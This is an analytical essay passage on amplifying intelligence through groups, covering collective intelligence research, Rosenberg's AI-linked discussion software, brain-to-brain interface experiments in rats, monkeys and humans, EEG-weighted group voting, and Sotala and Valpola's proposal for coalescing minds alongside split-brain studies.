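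In practice, people are bad at this discounting. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment in which partners reported confidence on a fixed non-verbal scale. This removed the harm from a weaker partner, but equal partners gained less than they did by talking freely. According to *Does interaction matter?*, always taking the more confident person's answer can beat both individuals even if they never interact. All these methods fail when confidence is misleading. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises experiments by Asher Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when the surer person was usually wrong, and did worse than individuals.

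### A general intelligence for groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same thing in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 192 small groups a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, thinking of uses for a brick, planning a shopping trip and typing out a difficult text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the differences in performance. That is typical of individual intelligence tests too, where the figure is 30 to 50 per cent, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*

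The factor also predicted how well groups did at a later task, with a correlation of 0.52 for playing checkers against a computer and 0.28 for designing a building. The members' average intelligence predicted these results less well. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns in conversation. If this is right, a manager could raise a group's intelligence without hiring smarter people.

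Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, were more doubtful. Combining the available studies, they found that the group factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, explaining about 7 per cent of the differences. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06 with performance, although earlier reviews of group performance had put that figure at 0.28. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt had failed at least partly. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably.

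A second meta-analysis that year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), was much more favourable. It covered 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so the disagreement is still largely between her collaborators and other researchers.

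The choice of tasks may explain part of it. Typing a text together or planning a shopping trip, as Woolley's groups did, probably tests teamwork more than reasoning. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of students problems with a single right answer. The members' individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's, far higher than in Woolley's work. Skill at reading emotions still helped, but equal turn-taking did not.

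This dispute matters less for superintelligence than it seems to, because a general factor would show that some groups are consistently better than others, but even the best group might do worse than its cleverest member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* reports a study of 48 groups, most with three members, in which the best member scored 21.5 on average and the group about 16, roughly the same as its average member. Bahrami and colleagues note that earlier research had generally found that groups rarely outperform their best members.

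### Discussions linked by software

Conversation works best with about four to seven people. Louis Rosenberg, founder of Unanimous AI, has tried to get around this limit with software called Thinkscape. It divides a large group into small ones that chat at the same time, and puts an AI agent in each. The agent picks out the main points and passes them to the agents in other groups, which raise them there. The software then estimates from the chat which answer has the most support. His company sells the software, and its employees have written most of the research on it.

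In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave linked groups of about 35 people an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. The groups got 80.5 per cent right, compared with 45.7 per cent for people working alone. The researchers converted the groups' score to an IQ of 128, taking the average individual as 100. To estimate how much of the gain came from pooling answers, they simulated votes from the answers of people who had worked alone. The simulated votes got 64.1 per cent right, equivalent to an IQ of 115. By these figures, pooling accounted for a bit more than half of the improvement in IQ.

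The rest of the gain may not come from the link. The simulated voters had worked alone, whereas the linked groups discussed each question for up to four minutes. Ordinary discussion in groups of five might have helped just as much. A better test would give unlinked small groups the same time to talk and then count their votes.

An IQ of 128 is also less remarkable for a group of 35 than for one person, because on a normal curve the best of 35 randomly chosen people would have an IQ of about 131 on average. Nobody in the comparison sample scored as high as the linked groups, so the groups may have beaten their best members, but probably not by much.

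Later studies had groups predict the results of sports matches. Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, emphasise that linked groups were right about 78 per cent of the 27 baseball games they felt confident about. They were right about only 41 per cent of the other 32. Overall, they picked the winner in 34 of 59 games, about two more than the betting odds implied for the teams they chose.

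In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (2026), Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans to bet against a points spread, which bookmakers set to make each side roughly equally likely to win the bet. The groups were right on 31 of 50 games, or 62 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the average individual. If 27 fans were each right 52 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 58 per cent of the time, or on 29 of 50 games. The fans' mistakes were surely not independent, so a real vote might have done worse. The researchers collected every fan's prediction before the discussion and could have counted those votes, but the paper doesn't report the result. The paper also gives a higher figure of 68 per cent for the groups, which leaves out the 12 games that people discussed least.

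In the newest study, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent that could search the internet into teams of four or five baseball fans. Teams picked the winner 76.4 per cent of the time with the agent and 60.0 per cent without it, but were no better at predicting the total number of runs. The internet contains betting odds and expert predictions, and nobody tested the AI alone, so it's unclear how much the fans contributed to the better picks.

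As of December 2026, researchers without ties to the company seem to have published no tests of the linked discussions on people. Brenne and Meske (2026) are independent, but their paper, *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, studied whether language models could reproduce the effects of a human swarm, because assembling people is expensive and slow. If the models can do this well, the people become unnecessary, and the result is no longer intelligence amplification.

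### Bostrom's case for networks and organisations

*SRG 4* summarises Nick Bostrom's argument that groups become more capable through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucracy and better ways of combining what people know. These are already improving gradually, and enough improvement might produce a collective superintelligence. The argument doesn't depend on any one piece of software.

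History gives this some support. The same discussion lists writing, printing, money, trade and a decline in violent conflict among the changes that have made human organisations smarter. Humanity can do far more than it could 5,000 years ago, although individual brains have hardly changed. One participant doubted that organisations could get much smarter than they already are, but that depends a lot on the kind of problem.

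The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry, is a good example of a mathematical problem that divided into parts. About a hundred mathematicians produced the proof, which takes up more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers, far more than one person could have written. But dividing the work made it hard to know what was finished. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, because he wrongly believed that a colleague had dealt with one large case. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the proof of that case, which is more than 1,200 pages long, in 2004.

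Team members need time to keep up with each other. Suppose each member spends 1 per cent of their working time on each of the others. A team of n people then does the work of n(1 − 0.01(n − 1)) people working without interruption. Ten people do the work of about nine, and fifty do the work of about 25. Beyond about 50, adding people reduces the total, and a team of 100 does the work of one person. If better communication halved the time people spent on each colleague, the best size would be about 100, and a team that size would do the work of about 50 people. This is a good argument for Bostrom's view that better connections could make groups much more capable.

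Real organisations avoid most of this burden by having people deal with only a few colleagues, although information gets lost as it passes from one person to the next. Groups may not need a fast connection between every pair of members. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem while each sent only about three messages an hour. People can send messages at that rate, but they can't copy themselves thousands of times or work for days without sleep.

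### Problems that need one insight

A group has less of an advantage when a problem needs a single new idea. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of thinking of it, the chance that at least one of n people will is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 people and over 99 per cent for 500. More people help only because any one of them might think of the idea alone, so a group of any size will fail if the idea is beyond every human mind.

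The group must also recognise the idea when somebody has it. A vote would be useless here, because one person with the right answer would lose to 99 without it. Discussion works better if the answer is easy to check. Blanchard and colleagues used puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Individuals got 48 per cent of these puzzles right, and pairs got 70 per cent. Pairs would get about 73 per cent right if they always succeeded when at least one member could solve the puzzle, and if the members' chances were independent. So the gain could have come almost entirely from one person explaining the answer to the other.

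A group could most clearly think something that none of its members could think alone when different people know different parts of the idea. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a difficult result. In less than six weeks, 27 people posted about 800 comments, often building on each other's half-formed suggestions, and found a proof. The participants included some of the world's best mathematicians, and they published their thoughts as they had them, which few groups do.

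Ordinary groups are bad at combining what their members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by having groups of students choose between candidates for a student office. When every member had all the facts, most groups picked the best candidate. When each member got only some of the facts in that candidate's favour, most groups picked someone else, even though the group as a whole still had them all. Psychologists call this way of distributing facts a hidden profile. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

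Probability explains part of the failure. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four members then has a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to only one has a 30 per cent chance. The discussion therefore consists mostly of what everyone already knew.

People often keep quiet about a fact because they don't realise it matters, and can't until they hear what somebody else knows. A faster connection would help if members ran out of time to mention everything, but solving this problem requires something that can compare what different people know and identify which facts fit together. Rosenberg's software is designed to do a version of this by sending each small group arguments it hasn't heard yet. Hidden profiles would test that feature better than basketball does, because the experimenters would know who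 held which facts and could check whether the software had brought them together.

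## Experiments that connect brains directly

Between 2013 and 2019, researchers at Duke University and the University of Washington carried out most of the best-known experiments linking brains directly, using rats, monkeys and people.

Some of these experiments send a signal from one brain into another. In others, a computer combines signals from several brains, and the participants affect each other only through a screen, if at all. Combining signals can raise a group's score even if the brains have no contact, so a high score doesn't prove that linking them helped.

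### Rats that choose the same lever

*A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pairs of rats in separate boxes. The first rat, the encoder, saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever for water. Electrodes recorded neurons in the part of its brain that controls movement. A computer compared their firing with an average from earlier trials and converted the difference into electrical pulses, with many pulses meaning "right" and few meaning "left". Other electrodes delivered the pulses to the same area of the second rat's brain. This rat, the decoder, saw lights above both levers and had to use the pulses to work out which lever to press. If it chose correctly, both rats got a drink.

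The three encoders pressed the correct lever 96 per cent of the time. The four decoders matched them 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and fell to chance when the researchers unplugged the stimulation cable. In a second experiment, two encoders used their whiskers to judge whether a gap was wide or narrow, and five decoders got 62 per cent right. The result was the same when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina.

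A choice between two equally likely options that is right with probability p carries

1 + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, if both kinds of mistake are equally common. With p = 0.643 this is about 0.06 bits, so the first set of rats would have needed about 17 trials to pass on one bit. Both halves of the link lost information. The decoders were right only 79 per cent of the time when the computer gave them clean pulses with no encoder involved.

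When the decoder made a mistake, the encoder did not get its extra drink, and the encoder's brain signals then became somewhat clearer. The statistical evidence for this was fairly weak (p ≈ 0.04), but it suggests that a sender can learn to send clearer signals.

Scientific American's *Bringing on the Borg rats?*, a blog post by a physiologist, pointed out that the decoder rats had already learned what the pulses meant. The pulses could just as well have come from a computer, so the experiment had not transferred a thought from one rat to another. It also offered only two choices and had only two to five rats in each group. As a harder test, the post proposed recording the brain activity of a rat that had learned to fear a place, reproducing it in an untrained rat, and seeing whether that rat froze there.

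Sam Deadwyler and colleagues did something closer to this in the same year. According to the review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, they recorded hippocampal activity in rats doing a short-term memory task and delivered it to rats that had not learned the task. The second group then performed better. This is stronger evidence that a link can carry something the receiver doesn't already have.

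### An imagined movement that moves another person's hand

Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, reported the first link between two people. Three pairs played a video game in which they had to shoot down rockets and let supply planes pass. The sender could see the game but had no controls. The receiver, about a mile away, had a hand on a touchpad but could not see the game. To fire:

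1. The sender imagined moving their right hand, which weakened a rhythm in their EEG.
2. The computer detected the change and moved a cursor towards a target.
3. When the cursor reached the target, the computer sent a command over the internet.
4. A magnetic coil stimulated the receiver's motor cortex, and the receiver's hand jerked up and fell back onto the touchpad.

The three pairs destroyed 83, 25 and 37.5 per cent of the rockets and 37.5, 19 and 0 per cent of the supply planes. They hit nothing in control rounds, when the researchers turned the coil over so its pulse could not move the receiver's hand. The receivers responded to nearly every working pulse, so most failures came from errors in reading the sender's brain. In the second pair, the sender's EEG looked much the same whether a rocket or a plane was on the screen.

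The receivers faced a blank wall and listened to music or an audiobook. They did not know when a rocket was coming and did not decide to fire. The sender in effect controlled another person's hand, which is far from two people thinking together.

Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent simple words to receivers by stimulating the visual area of the brain. Receivers saw either a flash of light or no flash, and decoded the sequence into a word, as with Morse code. The researchers recorded the signals from a single sender and played them to the receivers later, so the sender and receivers could not work on anything together.

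### Twenty questions with flashes of light

Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015), in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, combined conscious messages with a shared task. In each game, a computer showed one person, the respondent, one of eight objects. The other person, the inquirer, had to identify it with three yes-or-no questions. If the objects were animals, for example, the questions were whether the animal can fly, is a mammal and is a pet. Of the animals on the list, only the bat has the answers yes, yes and no.

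The inquirer chose each question with a mouse. The respondent answered by attending to one of two lights, which flashed 13 times a second for "yes" and 12 times a second for "no". The visual cortex responds in step with a flashing light, so EEG can show which light a person is attending to. If the answer was "yes", a magnetic pulse then made the inquirer see a flash, while a weaker pulse that produced no flash meant "no".

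Five pairs identified the object in 72 per cent of games. In control games, where a plastic spacer held the coil 2 centimetres from the inquirer's head, they succeeded in 18 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The computer read 93.5 per cent of the respondents' answers correctly, and the inquirers interpreted 94 per cent of the pulses correctly. At those rates, all three answers should get through correctly in about (0.935 × 0.94)³ ≈ 68 per cent of games, close to the 72 per cent the pairs achieved.

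Stocco and colleagues accepted that any of their pairs would probably have won every game by talking. They thought a link might work better than speech when one person cannot speak or the two share no language. But the respondent only had to look at the correct light, so a camera pointed at their eyes could have read most of the answers without EEG.

### Monkeys that share an arm

In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) implanted electrodes in the movement areas of four monkeys' brains and had two or three of the monkeys at a time control one virtual arm. Each monkey sat in its own room and watched the arm on a screen. A computer used the activity of each monkey's neurons to work out where it was trying to move the arm, then combined the results. The experiments did not send signals into any monkey's brain.

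In the task for three monkeys, the arm had to reach a target in three-dimensional space. Each monkey saw a flat view and controlled two of the three dimensions, sharing control of each equally with one partner. Any two monkeys could therefore complete the movement if the third did nothing, but they had to make larger movements. Over 11 sessions, the group's success rate rose from 20 to 78 per cent. Attempts that succeeded with all three monkeys contributing rose from 7 to 50 per cent of the total.

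The computer became no better at reading the individual monkeys over this period, so the researchers credited the improvement to teamwork. In one pair doing a simpler task, the delay between the monkeys' reactions shrank from about 200 milliseconds to 10. The monkeys seemed to learn to act together, but they may have done so just by watching the same arm.

Nobody reported how well one monkey would do on the three-dimensional task with control of the whole arm, so it is impossible to tell whether three monkeys controlled it better than one would have. In the same study, one pair hit 82 per cent of targets using joysticks and 86 per cent using brain signals, but took an average of 0.7 seconds to reach them with joysticks and 1.86 seconds with brain signals.

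### Four rats and a computer

*Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) makes the strongest claim that linked brains outperform single ones. The researchers implanted electrodes on both sides of rats' brains, in the area that handles touch. In the main task, they stimulated one side with one of two patterns of pulses, giving four rats the same pattern at the same time, and recorded neurons on the other side. A computer then guessed the pattern by taking a vote from all the recorded neurons, giving more weight to those that had been informative before.

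The four rats together gave the right answer 74.18 per cent of the time, compared with 61.28 per cent for single rats. Accuracy fell to about 61 per cent when the whole group was under anaesthetic, so the rats' brains had to be active for this to work well. But no rat received anything from another rat's brain. The computer combined four readings of the same event, which should improve accuracy even if the rats were kept apart.

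To estimate how much averaging improves accuracy, suppose each rat's signal averages +d for one pattern and −d for the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. If the computer guesses from the sign of the signal, it is right with probability Φ(d), the chance that a standard normal variable is below d. An accuracy of 61.28 per cent corresponds to d ≈ 0.287. Averaging four independent signals halves the noise, which doubles the ratio of signal to noise to about 0.573 and raises the accuracy to Φ(0.573) ≈ 0.72.

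Averaging alone would therefore give about 72 per cent. The observed accuracy is about 2.5 points higher, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. It could also come from the weighting. If two rats had signals twice as strong as the other two, the best weights would give about 73 per cent for the same average accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the rats' errors were independent. If the rats made some of the same mistakes, pooling would give less than 72 per cent and leave more of the result unexplained. The researchers could record each rat separately, combine the recordings afterwards with the same software, and see whether the rats do better when they work at the same time.

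In another task, information did pass between the rats. The researchers gave the first rat one of the two patterns, and the computer guessed which one from the rat's neurons. The computer then gave the pattern it had guessed to the second rat, and repeated the process with a third rat and then the first again. It identified the original pattern correctly at all four steps 35.37 per cent of the time, compared with 15.63 per cent when a single rat did four steps in a row and (1/2)⁴ = 6.25 per cent expected from guessing.

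Pooling can't explain this result, because each step used only one rat. Taking the fourth root of each overall success rate gives an accuracy of about 77 per cent per step for the chain, against 63 per cent for single rats. The researchers suggest that animals in a group share the burden of paying attention. That would be a benefit of taking turns, which doesn't require any contact between brains. Differences between rats or sessions might also explain the result. The computer also had its own guess after every step, and it could have stored the original pattern without error and without using the rats.

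The same problem affects the study's best-known result, a weather forecast. The computer converted rises and falls in temperature and air pressure into pulses, then guessed from the rats' neurons which pulses they had received. If the guesses were "temperature rising" and "pressure falling", it gave all three rats a pattern that meant a higher chance of rain. The group completed the whole sequence correctly 41 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without stimulation. But the researchers had written the forecasting rule and the computer already had the weather data, so by the removal test the rats made the forecast worse.

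### Two senders and one receiver

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) linked three people at a time. They played a simplified version of Tetris in which the only choice was whether to rotate a falling block to fill a gap. Two senders could see the gap, but the receiver could not. The senders answered by attending to flashing lights, as in the "20 Questions" study. The receiver got two magnetic pulses eight seconds apart, one for each sender's answer, and saw a flash if the answer was "rotate". The receiver then made the choice using EEG, so nobody had to press anything. A second round let the senders correct a mistake.

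Five groups chose correctly in an average of 13 out of 16 trials (81 per cent), compared with the 8 expected from guessing. The researchers made one sender in each group unreliable by changing that sender's answer to the wrong one in 10 of the 16 trials. Nobody told the receivers which sender this was, but they saw the result of each trial and came to rely more on the reliable sender.

BrainNet lets a receiver learn whom to trust, as people do in conversation, but the unreliable sender still did some harm. On a measure that accounts for both missed rotations and unnecessary ones, the groups did significantly worse than their better senders. This is a familiar problem with groups, which often fall short of their best member.

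The receiver's decisions shared 0.336 bits of information per decision with the better sender's and 0.051 bits with the worse sender's, where perfect communication would be 1 bit. The researchers estimated that the small sample inflated these figures by about 0.045 bits, which is a small part of the better sender's figure but almost all of the worse sender's.

### Brain signals that weight a vote

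Riccardo Poli, Davide Valeriani and colleagues at the University of Essex have used EEG to improve group decisions without sending signals into anyone's brain. Each person decides alone, for example, whether an image contains a target. Software uses their brain activity and response time to estimate how likely they are to be right, and weights their vote accordingly.

EEG can help because brain activity differs around a mistake. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014) lists several such signals, including a slow wave that builds up as a person prepares to respond and is smaller before wrong answers than before right ones. People also tend to answer faster when they are sure, so measuring response times alone could provide part of the benefit.

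The gain from good weights can be large. Suppose one member has a 90 per cent chance of being right on a particular image and says "yes", while two others each have a 60 per cent chance and say "no". If their errors are independent, "yes" is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8.

A majority vote would therefore choose the wrong answer four times out of five in such cases.

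Valeriani and colleagues (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, compared this kind of voting with alternatives in three experiments. Groups using it did better than those using majority votes or votes weighted by members' stated confidence. Letting members communicate through the computer raised their individual error rates by almost 50 per cent, which made the groups perform worse. Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, tested a version that can give an answer as soon as the fastest member has voted and improves it as others respond. It made groups faster and more accurate in two realistic, militarily relevant tasks.

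These systems are the most useful results in this field so far, and they work by keeping people separate. Bahrami's pairs did better by telling each other how confident they were. The Essex software shares similar information without conversation and gains more from pooling, but no member of the group learns anything from the others or has a thought they could not have had alone.

### How the links compare with speech

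The human experiments sent signals from one brain to another very slowly. Rao's pairs had to wait at least 22 seconds between attempts, and on average the receiver's response carried about 0.53 bits of information on whether the sender had fired. Stocco's pairs conveyed about 16 bits over 30 answers, and a session averaged about 50 seconds per answer, including setting up each game. A round of BrainNet took at least 28 seconds: 10 for the senders to answer, 8 between the two pulses and 10 for the receiver to decide.

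| Link between people | Bits per message | Seconds per message | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues (2014) | 0.53 | at least 22 | at most 0.024 |
| Stocco and colleagues (2015) | 0.53 | about 50 | about 0.011 |
| BrainNet (2019), better sender | 0.34 | at least 28 | at most 0.012 |

Ordinary conversation is roughly 500 to 1,200 times as fast, at about 13 bits per second. The rate for Rao's pairs is an overestimate because it leaves out the computer's mistakes in reading the sender.

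The main obstacle is getting information into the receiver's brain. Hafi, Brik and colleagues (2026), in *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces*, give a rate of more than 6 to 12 bits per second for the best devices that read the brain without surgery. But a magnetic pulse that produces either a flash or no flash can carry at most one bit, and safety rules kept the pulses 8 to 20 seconds apart. Cochlear implants carry much more by imitating signals that the ear normally sends to the brain, but no known nerve delivers thoughts to the brain in this way.

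Little new work connecting people's brains seems to have appeared since 2020. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a systematic review from 2021, found that applications had so far sent only binary information. A January 2026 review, *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, still uses Grau's experiment and BrainNet as its examples of links between people.

Some researchers have linked people with animals instead. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (2025) describes a person wearing an EEG cap who steered two mice with eight commands, each telling one or both to turn left or right. Choosing one of eight commands conveys up to 3 bits, but the mice had electrodes in their brains, which no one would implant in healthy people for this purpose.

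Hafi and colleagues list an "internet of minds" among the possible uses of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. A faster network would have made almost no difference to the experiments so far. In Rao's experiment, sending the command over the internet took about 10 milliseconds, while the safety rules required waiting 20 seconds between pulses.

### A fair test of amplification

To show that a link makes a group more intelligent, researchers would have to find that the linked group does better than the same people talking freely for the same length of time. The group would also have to do better than the pooled answers of its members working alone and any computer in the link working by itself.

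The comparison by Valeriani and colleagues comes closest, since their EEG-assisted groups did better than groups that communicated. But members of the communicating groups could exchange only limited messages through a computer, and had to judge images quickly. Conversation is much more useful when people have time to explain their reasons, or when each knows something the others don't.

The best argument for continuing these experiments is that a link might carry things that people can't say. Rao and colleagues give the example of a surgeon or violinist who can't tell a beginner exactly how to move their fingers, because much of our knowledge of movement is unconscious. A link that passed on this knowledge would be useful even if it were no faster than speech. So far, the senders could have put every message between people in these experiments into a word or two. Researchers could test whether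 a link can do more by having one group of beginners learn a movement through a link to an expert's brain, while another group watches and listens to the same expert.

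## When linked brains would count as one mind

A fast link would not be enough to merge two minds. Exchanging messages is different from sharing memories, and neither is the same as having one stream of thought.

When people exchange messages, a sender decides what to pass on and a receiver interprets it. Every experiment with linked human brains so far has worked this way. When people share memories, each can recall what the other has learned without anyone deciding to send it, but they may still be thinking about different things. When two people have one stream of conscious thought, it draws on both brains, and neither person can be busy with something else.

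### Coalescence

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) use "coalescence" to mean joining brains so closely that each mind can consciously access what the others know. Minds might share memories only occasionally in a light coalescence, while a full one would also merge their streams of thought.

The corpus callosum is a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres (axons) that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. In some tests, the hemispheres of these "split-brain" patients then behave like two people, neither of whom knows what the other has seen. Sotala and Valpola use the corpus callosum as their model for joining minds. If cutting it turns one mind into two, adding similar connections between two people's brains might turn their two minds into one. Removing those connections would presumably leave two minds again, each without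 access to what the other knew.

Suppose that something in economics resembles something in physics, but only a person with deep knowledge of both subjects would notice. An economist and a physicist could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to know that it was worth the time. If their minds coalesced, a thought about economics could bring up the relevant physics as easily as one memory brings up another. This would solve the problem of hidden profiles, in which group members keep quiet about facts because they can't see why those facts matter.

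However, one person can already study both subjects. Physicists who retrain as economists probably notice connections that their colleagues miss, but they are not superintelligent. Merging two specialists would produce something similar without the years of study. Merging fifty could bring a much larger gain, because nobody lives long enough to master fifty fields.

### How an exocortex might join a mind

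Sotala and Valpola think that a direct connection between two brains would probably leave only one focus of conscious attention, because a biological brain seems unable to support several. They would rather give each person an exocortex, the artificial brain extension described earlier, and connect people through these devices. The plan rests on three assumptions:

1. Most of the cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones.
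2. Researchers already understand fairly well how the cortex produces attention and the processes underlying consciousness.
3. The cortex can transfer knowledge between its areas, so an exocortex could gradually take over some of the brain's work.

They rely on a mechanism called biased competition. At any moment, several things may compete to be represented in an area of the cortex. Other areas send signals that favour whatever fits with their own activity. The option with the most support wins, and it then supports matching options elsewhere. If you are looking for a friend in a red coat, the goal favours red things in the areas that handle colour. The coat wins there, which helps the face above it win in the areas that recognise faces, and soon much of the cortex is representing the same person.

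An exocortex could take part if it followed the same rule and had enough connections for either side to change the outcome of the other's competition. The same mechanism could unite two brains. These signals would help determine what the receiving brain was already thinking about, rather than giving it something to think about as a message does.

The evidence for a common algorithm is fairly good. Besides the experiments that rerouted vision in newborn animals, Sotala and Valpola cite a device that turns pictures into patterns of touch on the tongue. Users feel tickling at first, but with practice the sensation comes to feel like seeing. Mice normally have two kinds of colour receptor, and mice born with a gene for a third learned to use the extra information. Adults are less adaptable, though. An adult who loses the brain area for colour vision may never see colour again, while a young child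 with the same injury would probably recover. Sotala and Valpola suggest keeping the exocortex adaptable, but the adult brain would still have to learn to use it.

Some evidence also suggests that knowledge can move between brain areas. New memories depend heavily on the hippocampus and later come to rely more on the cortex. Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping half apparently has no memory of what happened until both halves have been awake together. But these transfers are between parts of a brain that grew up connected, so they are weak evidence about a device that an adult receives.

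The second assumption is the most doubtful. Biased competition can explain why one object gets attention rather than another, but that doesn't show that any system with this mechanism is a single conscious mind. The leading theories of consciousness disagree about what else is necessary.

### Whether one brain could understand another

Bostrom's objection to downloading thoughts, which *SRG 4* summarises, might also apply to merging minds. The pattern of activity that means "dog" in one person's brain depends on that person's history, so engineers can't connect each neuron to its counterpart in another brain, which may not exist.

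The reply is that brains can learn what the signals mean, as they do with cochlear implants. If two linked people often look at dogs together, the first person's "dog" pattern will often arrive while the second person's brain is also representing a dog, so the second brain can learn to associate the two. Each area of the cortex learns what signals from neighbouring areas mean in much the same way. Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex to take at least days to integrate with a brain, and more likely months or years.

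If every pair of people had to learn each other's patterns, a group of 100 would need 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 rounds of learning. Sotala and Valpola propose a standard interface instead. Each exocortex would learn to translate between its owner's brain and a common code, so the group would need only 100 rounds. People who had never met could then connect immediately, just as strangers can talk if they both know English.

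This reply works best for things that both people have experienced. The economist's brain has no pattern for an idea that only physicists learn, so it has nothing to associate with the incoming signal. But a merged mind would not have to copy every concept into both brains. The brain areas that control your hand can act on what you see without processing the image themselves, and the economist's brain might use the physicist's conclusions in a similar way. Bostrom's objection is therefore stronger against downloading knowledge from one brain into another than against connecting the brains and leaving the knowledge where it is.

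### What split-brain patients reveal

The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and it receives what appears on the right side of the visual field. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what appears on the left. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a split-brain patient was shown the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reported seeing only "dog" but drew a fire with the left hand, and neither hemisphere combined the words into "hot dog".

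Researchers could give the same test to linked people. They would show one person the word "hot" and the other the word "dog", then check whether the two think of a hot dog without deciding to tell each other anything.

The classic view is that split-brain patients have two conscious minds, one of which can't speak. But in daily life each patient seems like one ordinary person and reports feeling unchanged. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that patients could indicate where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, using speech or either hand. The researchers argued that these patients have one mind with divided perception. Critics replied that the hemispheres may have learned to cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

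In a 2020 joint review, *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues from both sides of the debate agreed that the evidence could not settle whether there was one mind or two. They also considered partial unity, in which two subjects share some experiences and decisions but not others. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) supports Pinto's view. A split-brain patient did not automatically combine what appeared on the two sides of the visual field, and did not notice the failure, but could combine it deliberately. The researchers concluded that conscious thought remains unified while automatic processing divides.

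Bekir and colleagues found much less unity in three new patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. In one test, the researchers touched a blindfolded woman's finger and asked her to show where. She was right in all 26 trials when she responded with the same hand, but in only 4 of 30 when she had to show the matching place on the other hand. Guessing would have given about 7 or 8 correct answers in those 30 trials.

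Surgeons left a fourth patient, BT, with about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum because finishing the cut would have been dangerous. He scored 10 out of 10 both with the same hand and across hands, and did well on all the other tests. Brain scans by the same group, reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025), showed that activity was still widely coordinated between the hemispheres in patients with such remnants.

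BT had six years to recover before the main tests, and some similar patients tested within months of surgery had shown partial disconnection. His brain may therefore have needed years to reroute its signals. He is also only one person, and most tests had ten trials or fewer. Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science* that the researchers don't know whether a unified mind requires a critical number of fibres.

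None of these tests directly shows how many minds are present. A failure to respond might mean that there are two minds, or that one mind can't get the information to the correct hand. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options by imagining the activity assigned to that option, then reading the choice from each hemisphere with a brain scanner. Two independent minds should agree about a quarter of the time, and a single mind nearly always. The same test would suit linked people, but some rates of agreement in between would be hard to classify, because a person can influence another's choice without merging with them.

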